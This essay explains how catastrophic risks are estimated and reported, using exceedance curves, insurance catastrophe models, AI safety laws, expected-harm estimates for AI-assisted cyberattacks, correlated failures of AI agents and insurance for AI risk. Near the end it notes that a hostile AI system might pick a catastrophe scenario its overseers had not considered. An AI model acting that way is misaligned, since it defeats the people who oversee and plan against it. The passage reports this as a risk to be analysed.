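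In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Even if both groups agreed on how bad such a catastrophe would be, their estimates of the expected harm would differ by a factor of about 167. Taleb's criticism concerns the size of a catastrophe, but the probability of an unprecedented event can be just as uncertain in relative terms.

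Since nobody can score these forecasts for decades, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose rewarding teams for predicting the median forecast of another skilled team. This gives feedback within days, but it measures agreement, and both teams may be wrong. The researchers also want forecasters to practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. The organisers of a simulation know the true probabilities and can run it millions of times, so they could test whether someone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. They would still have to show that the skill carries over to real catastrophes.

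## How should estimates of catastrophic risk be reported?

Analysts who have estimated an exceedance curve usually publish only one or two numbers from it, and readers must base their decisions on those. Readers who see only a 0.5% chance of more than 1,000 deaths cannot tell the mild version of the earlier example from the severe one. An expected loss of 15,000 deaths, reported alone, could describe either the severe version or a hazard that kills exactly 15,000 people every time.

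### Five formats

| Format | What readers learn | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| One expected loss | The average harm, which they can add to other averages | Whether it comes from many small losses or a few huge ones |
| One threshold probability | How often losses pass one size | How far losses go beyond that size |
| List of scenarios with likelihoods and consequences | The causes, and what a safety measure would prevent | Scenarios that nobody thought of |
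| Frequency-fatality curve | How often accidents reach each death toll | The causes, and usually the margin of error |
| Insurer's exceedance curve with the average annual loss | The average and the loss in a bad year | Hazards outside the model |

The list of scenarios comes from the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), they rejected the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as a set of triplets $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. The hurricane example in the first section is such a set, with five storm categories as scenarios. Sorting the triplets by consequence and adding the likelihoods from the worst downward gives the exceedance curve.

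Critics of reactor safety studies had complained that no list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added an entry for everything the analysts had not thought of. An incident record covers catastrophes from every cause, so it can be used to bound the probability of that entry, though not its consequences. If the listed scenarios in our example add up to a 0.1% chance per incident of more than 1,000 deaths, the upper bound of 1.487% leaves at most about 1.4% for the unlisted ones.

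Frequency-fatality (F-N) curves are exceedance curves for industrial accidents. They plot the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more people against $N$, on logarithmic axes. Regulators draw limit lines on the same chart. A long-standing Dutch guideline for hazardous sites allows a frequency of one in 100,000 per year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, and divides that limit by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. A site exactly on that line would have a tail contribution beyond 1,000 deaths of about one millionth of a death per year. If the line started at the same point but fell only tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, the tail contribution would be about 1,600 times as large, even with deaths capped at 8 billion. Readers can hardly judge this difference by eye, because areas on a logarithmic chart do not correspond to expected deaths.

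Insurers build their exceedance probability curves by simulation. *Taking a Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* (2012) describes the method used by AIR Worldwide, a firm that sells catastrophe models. Its scientists simulate, for example, 10,000 versions of the coming year, calculate the insured losses in each, and rank the years from worst to best. The exceedance probability of a loss is its rank divided by 10,000, so the loss with a 1% exceedance probability is the one in the hundredth-worst year. Simulating more years makes the curve smoother but adds no historical evidence.

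AIR Worldwide estimated that insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide average 59 billion dollars a year, with a 1% chance of reaching at least 206 billion in any year. In 2011, earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand and floods in Thailand helped to bring insured losses to 110 billion, nearly twice the average. By AIR's estimates, losses that large have about a 6.7% chance of occurring in any year, which is equivalent to once every 15 years on average. An insurer who knew only the average loss could not have told how unusual 2011 was.

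These probabilities depend on the region as well as the unit of time. According to the same models, an insured hurricane loss as large as Katrina's has a yearly probability of 0.08% in Louisiana but nearly 5% in the United States as a whole. The global figures also leave out regions and hazards that the firm had not modelled. Its models covered 86% of insured catastrophe losses between 2001 and 2011, and between 59% and 96% in individual years. If the average annual loss of 59 billion dollars covers the same 86%, the full figure would be about 69 billion.

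### A model report for the running record

To write a full report on our 200 incidents, we also need the losses below the threshold. Suppose 180 incidents killed nobody and the other 20 killed 900, 700, 500, 400, 380, 340, 300, 260, 240, 220, 200, 180, 160, 140, 140, 130, 120, 120, 110 and 110 people. That makes 5,650 deaths, and the Hill estimate of the tail index is 1.2, as in the section on extreme value theory. The report could begin like this:

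| Quantity per incident | Estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than 1,000 deaths | None observed; at most 1.49% | Independent incidents, no missing catastrophes |
| Limited expected loss | 28 deaths observed; at least 14 and at most 55 | Same expected loss for every incident, whatever came before |
| Tail index | 1.2, with a rough interval of 0.67 to 1.73 | Power law above 100 deaths |

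The bounds on the limited expected loss come from the betting methods described earlier. The upper bound requires no outside knowledge of the largest possible loss, because the limited expected loss counts every loss above 1,000 deaths as 1,000.

Each of the three bounds in the first two rows has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 15%. An analyst who wants 95% confidence in all three together can compute each at 98.3% confidence, which raises the bound on the probability from 1.49% to 2.03%. The analyst should state in the report whether the 95% applies to each bound separately or to all three together.

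The tail contribution should have its own table, because it depends on assumptions that we cannot settle from the record. The figures below are upper limits in deaths per incident. They all use the 1.487% bound, so readers who prefer a lower probability can scale them down in proportion.

| Shape of the curve beyond 1,000 deaths | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
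| No assumption | 134 | 14,900 | 119 million |
| Power law, index 0.67 | 51 | 395 | 8,500 |
| Power law, index 1 | 34 | 103 | 236 |
| Power law, index 1.2 | 27 | 56 | 71 |
| Power law, index 1.73 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

Readers can ignore the choice of cap if the index is 1.73, but the cap determines the answer almost completely if nothing is assumed about the shape. A reader who knows of an engineering reason for a low cap, or has data on the tail from a similar industry, can find the relevant entry without repeating the analysis.

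The report should also state how much of any overall figure comes from losses that nobody has observed. The fitted power law with an index of 1.2 gives a 0.63% chance of more than 1,000 deaths and, with a cap of 8 billion, a tail contribution of 30 deaths. Adding the 28 deaths from below the threshold gives an expected loss of 58 deaths per incident, just over half of which comes from incidents deadlier than any in the record. With an index of 1.73, the expected loss is 31 deaths and the unobserved share is 8%. With an index of 0.67 and the probability held at its upper bound, the share is over 99%.

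Finally, readers should learn what would change the estimates.

| New information | Effect |
|---|---|
| 200 more incidents without a catastrophe | The probability bound falls to 0.75%, and the tail table's entries halve |
| One incident with 2,000 deaths | The probability bound rises to about 2.3%, the observed limited expected loss to 33, and the tail index falls to 1.07 |
| One incident with a million deaths | The first two figures change by the same amounts, but the tail index falls to 0.81 |
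| Proof that no incident can kill more than 10,000 people | Only the first column of the tail table remains |
| Discovery that the incidents came in 40 groups of five with shared outcomes | The probability bound rises to 7.2%, and the tail table's entries grow nearly fivefold |

Publishing such a table in advance makes it harder for an analyst to explain away bad news later. The table also helps analysts decide what to study. For an unknown shape and a cap of 8 billion deaths, another 200 clean incidents would halve the entry, but collecting them would take 20 years at ten a year. An engineering study that proved a cap of 10,000 deaths would reduce the same entry by a factor of almost 900,000.

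### When one expected loss is enough

Analysts still have good reasons to publish a single expected loss. Expected losses can be added across hazards, unlike exceedance probabilities and quantiles. A government that faces ten hazards can sum their expected losses even if the hazards tend to strike together. In an example from AIR Worldwide, a company's 1% loss is about 700 million dollars for hurricanes alone and 866 million once the models include earthquakes and thunderstorms. Nobody could calculate the second figure from the 1% losses of the three hazards. An insurer also has to quote one premium, and applying a rule that benefits must exceed costs requires one figure for each. If analysts refuse to publish an expected loss, someone less careful may publish one instead.

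Authors can defend a single figure if they name the cap or tail assumption behind it, justify that assumption with evidence from outside the record, and report the unobserved share. Authors who compare hazards should treat all the tails the same way, since the cap alone will make a hazard capped at 10,000 deaths look safer than one capped at 8 billion. The decision should also stay the same under the other plausible entries in the tail table.

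The earlier safety measure, which halves every loss at a cost equivalent to 10 deaths per incident, is worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds 20 deaths. Losses below the threshold average 28, so on the central estimate the measure is worthwhile even without any contribution from the tail. If the cost is equivalent to 25 deaths, the expected loss has to exceed 50. The measure is still worthwhile at the central estimate of 58, but not at 31, the expected loss given by an index of 1.73, which is within the interval. An official who saw only the 58 would not know that the decision depends on an index estimated from 20 incidents.

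### Laws that define an AI catastrophe by a threshold

AI regulation has adopted both thresholds and expected losses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must arise from a single incident.

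The legal definition sets a minimum size for a catastrophe but no maximum probability, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a yearly chance of one in 1,000 is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises developers only for breaking safety frameworks they write themselves. The low threshold does make estimation easier, because 20 incidents in our record pass it, while none passes 1,000 deaths.

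The companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues examined, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerned additional expected harm "at severe scale", OpenAI's concerned what a model can do, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues therefore translate the companies' wording into expected harm, following Koessler and colleagues' *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), which recommends expected harm as the common unit for risks from misuse. Koessler and colleagues recommend using such estimates to help choose capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

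### Expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues take their procedure from Murray and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Analysts define attack scenarios, break each into steps, estimate the harm without AI, choose test scores that indicate a model's relevant skills, estimate how much AI adds, and sum the results. For attack type $j$, the expected yearly harm is

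$$E(H_j) = N_j \times P_j \times h_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts, $P_j$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the average harm of a success.

The baseline for losses from cyberattacks is 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to a trillion. It comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute and colleagues, who combined British and American surveys of victims with figures on security spending. For comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to 16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues divide the 500 billion among ten types of attack and choose the numbers so that they add up to the total. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost an average of 4 million dollars each, for a total of 100 billion.

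They then estimate the effect of releasing Anthropic's model Mythos Preview to the public without special safeguards. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues therefore give AI-assisted attacks on large companies a 60% chance of success. They assume that AI leads to 5,000 more such attempts a year, which adds $12 billion in harm. Similar assumptions for the other nine types bring the total to $67.9 billion.

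That total depends little on the test. A model that never completes the simulated attack would still add 49.9 billion dollars by the same method, because 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks. The success rates for those attacks are guesses that do not use the test result. Anterola and colleagues say that nearly all their inputs are their own illustrative values. They also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the common attacks, the total would fall to 30.7 billion dollars.

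To use expert judgment, analysts ask experts for the probability of each step of an attack, given that the earlier steps succeeded, and multiply the answers. Anterola and colleagues show this with probabilities from Barrett and colleagues, who asked experts about ransomware attacks on smaller firms. The product is 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the test. Anterola and colleagues leave it out of their total because the ransomware attacks differ from the one in the test, but using it would lower the total to about 52 billion.

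Anterola and colleagues give only one range for their estimate of 67.9 billion, from 13.6 billion to 135.8 billion, and it reflects uncertainty in the baseline. Murray and colleagues' method calls for low, central and high values for every input, which a simulation combines into a distribution. Anterola and colleagues postpone that step. The success rate is also uncertain because it comes from only ten test runs. The 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 is 26% to 88%, which would put the total anywhere from 58 billion to 76 billion.

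The same arithmetic is also a problem for the paper's proposed capability threshold, which does not rely on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on its model's completion rate is above zero. This rule is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering the requirement, but the bound is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For models with no completions in 10 runs, the paper lists a success rate below 5%. With 95% confidence, 10 failures show only that the rate is below 26%, and it would take 59 failures in a row to show that it is below 5%.

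Anterola and colleagues compare their total, an added 67.9 billion dollars a year, with the billion-dollar threshold in SB 53. By this standard, safeguards would have to reduce dangerous use to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They acknowledge that the law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas most of their total comes from many small attacks. We can also use their table to estimate the probability of passing the legal threshold. Only two types of attack, on critical infrastructure and on whole countries, cost more than a billion dollars per success on average. In the same model that produces the 67.9 billion dollar total, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these types a year, or one in 380 years.

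The second figure assumes that every success costs its type's average, so it misses attacks of other types that turn out far worse than usual. The table also implies that billion-dollar attacks would happen about seven times a year without AI, which anyone could compare with the public record. Reporting both figures would give regulators a better idea of what makes up the 67.9 billion.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues list six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, but do not carry out the multiplication. They conclude that there is too little evidence to set a threshold, and they assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm. An analyst who does multiply the probabilities of the stages will underestimate the risk if an attacker can obtain a pathogen by several routes and the analysis includes only one, because the chance of success at that stage is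 higher than for any single route.

### Dependence between AI failures

Multiplying averages gives too low a figure if the factors rise and fall together, as the number and severity of incidents in a year can. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula from bank lending to AI agents, systems that act with little supervision. They calculate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches. If half of all harmful actions cause 1 unit of damage to one system, and the other half cause 9 units to each of 9 systems, the average severity and the average reach are both 5. Their product is 25, but the average damage per harmful action is 41.

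Nagaraj and Lee focus mainly on many agents that share one underlying model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, 10 fail per day, whether the failures are independent or a common flaw makes all the agents fail together. On the worst 1% of days, an average of about 19 agents fail if the failures are independent, but all 1,000 fail if there is a common flaw. Adding agents cannot diversify that risk away. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem, so their work offers a way to structure estimates but does not estimate the harm itself.

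### Scenarios for underwriters

Incident records can't provide a frequency for a type of event that has never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose getting one from insurance underwriters. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, such as one in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to make a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

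The estimates go into a compound Poisson model, in which catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ and each causes a random loss $Z$. The total loss over $t$ years is

$$L(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i, \qquad E\,L(t) = \lambda t\,\xi,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes and $\xi$ is the average loss. An analyst adds up $\lambda \xi$ over all the observed and imagined types of catastrophe, and each new story adds another term. This is Kaplan and Garrick's list with an average in place of a fixed consequence. The stories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same catastrophe twice.

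Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not use such stories underestimates the expected loss by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$ for each scenario, where $\pi$ is the chance of thinking of the scenario anyway. But they measure this shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate rather than the true risk. Suppose the underwriters put a scenario at 200 deaths a year and $\pi$ is 30%. An analyst without the stories would then estimate 60 deaths a year on average. If the true figure is 20, that analyst is closer than the underwriters. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors in the size of a loss average out to zero, which nobody can check if no catastrophes have occurred.

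The proposal addresses exaggerated fears by keeping the underwriters separate from the storytellers, so that someone can assign a very low frequency to a vivid but far-fetched story. This separation is probably the most useful part of the proposal, and it does not depend on the mathematics.

To handle the tail, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite and that a moment-generating function exists. In its usual form, the second condition holds only if the exceedance curve falls at least exponentially, so it excludes power laws and log-normal distributions. They nevertheless present the framework as suitable for distributions with massive extremes. A cap on losses would satisfy both conditions, but the estimate could then depend on the cap, as in the tail table above.

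The estimate does not cover catastrophes that nobody has imagined. The paper also concedes that real attacks may come in clusters and that a hostile AI system might deliberately choose a scenario its overseers had not considered.

### How insurers limit the tail

Insurers who cannot estimate catastrophic losses can refuse to cover them. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), illustrates this with an invented portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies. Each policy pays up to 2 million dollars, and together they bring in 150 million a year in premiums. Ordinary incidents cost 50 million a year, which the insurer can estimate from its own claims. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and a hidden flaw in it could affect them all at once. Since this has never happened, Gen Re gives no probability or expected loss, only a maximum loss of 4,000 times 2 million,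 or 8 billion dollars.

The insurer can make the unknown probability matter much less by lowering that maximum in the contract. If each policy pays at most 100,000 dollars for failures of shared software, the same event costs 400 million. The 100 million the insurer has left each year after ordinary claims, before expenses, would cover the expected cost of the shared failure if its yearly probability were below 1.25% under the original contract, or below 25% under the new one.

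The contract caps only the insurer's loss. If all 4,000 customers lost 2 million dollars each, they would bear 7.6 billion themselves. Gen Re also notes that the 400 million is correct only if the insurer knows which customers rely on which software. If a failure reached all 10,000 customers, it would cost the insurer a billion dollars, more than six years of premiums. Insurers exclude some extreme events entirely. Lloyd's of London requires its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks.

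Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers already carry AI risks they have not priced, because older policies do not mention AI. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the market's growth. They expect past claims to be a poor guide to future losses, since the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months and three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments. They recommend a shared incident database and propose that insurers also use safety test results to set prices.

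Safety tests have the same difficulty with rare events as incident records. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a harmful response that occurs on one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, but ten billion user prompts would trigger it about 100 times. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, fitting a line to the highest scores, and extending it to rarer prompts.

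Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on real prompts from user conversations labeled "toxic", scoring each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models they tested. Such a forecast fails if a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, just as a curve fitted to ordinary losses fails if the worst losses have a different cause. They respond by training the model so that its worst scores follow the line used for the forecast. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. The scores measure how close a model comes to failing, so an insurer would still have to estimate the damage a failure would cause.

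For the largest AI risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurance to be enough. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, government guarantees, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The mutual insurer can pay out only what its members have contributed or promised, and the bondholders can lose only what they invested. Any loss beyond those amounts falls on the government or the victims, who have no contract limiting it.
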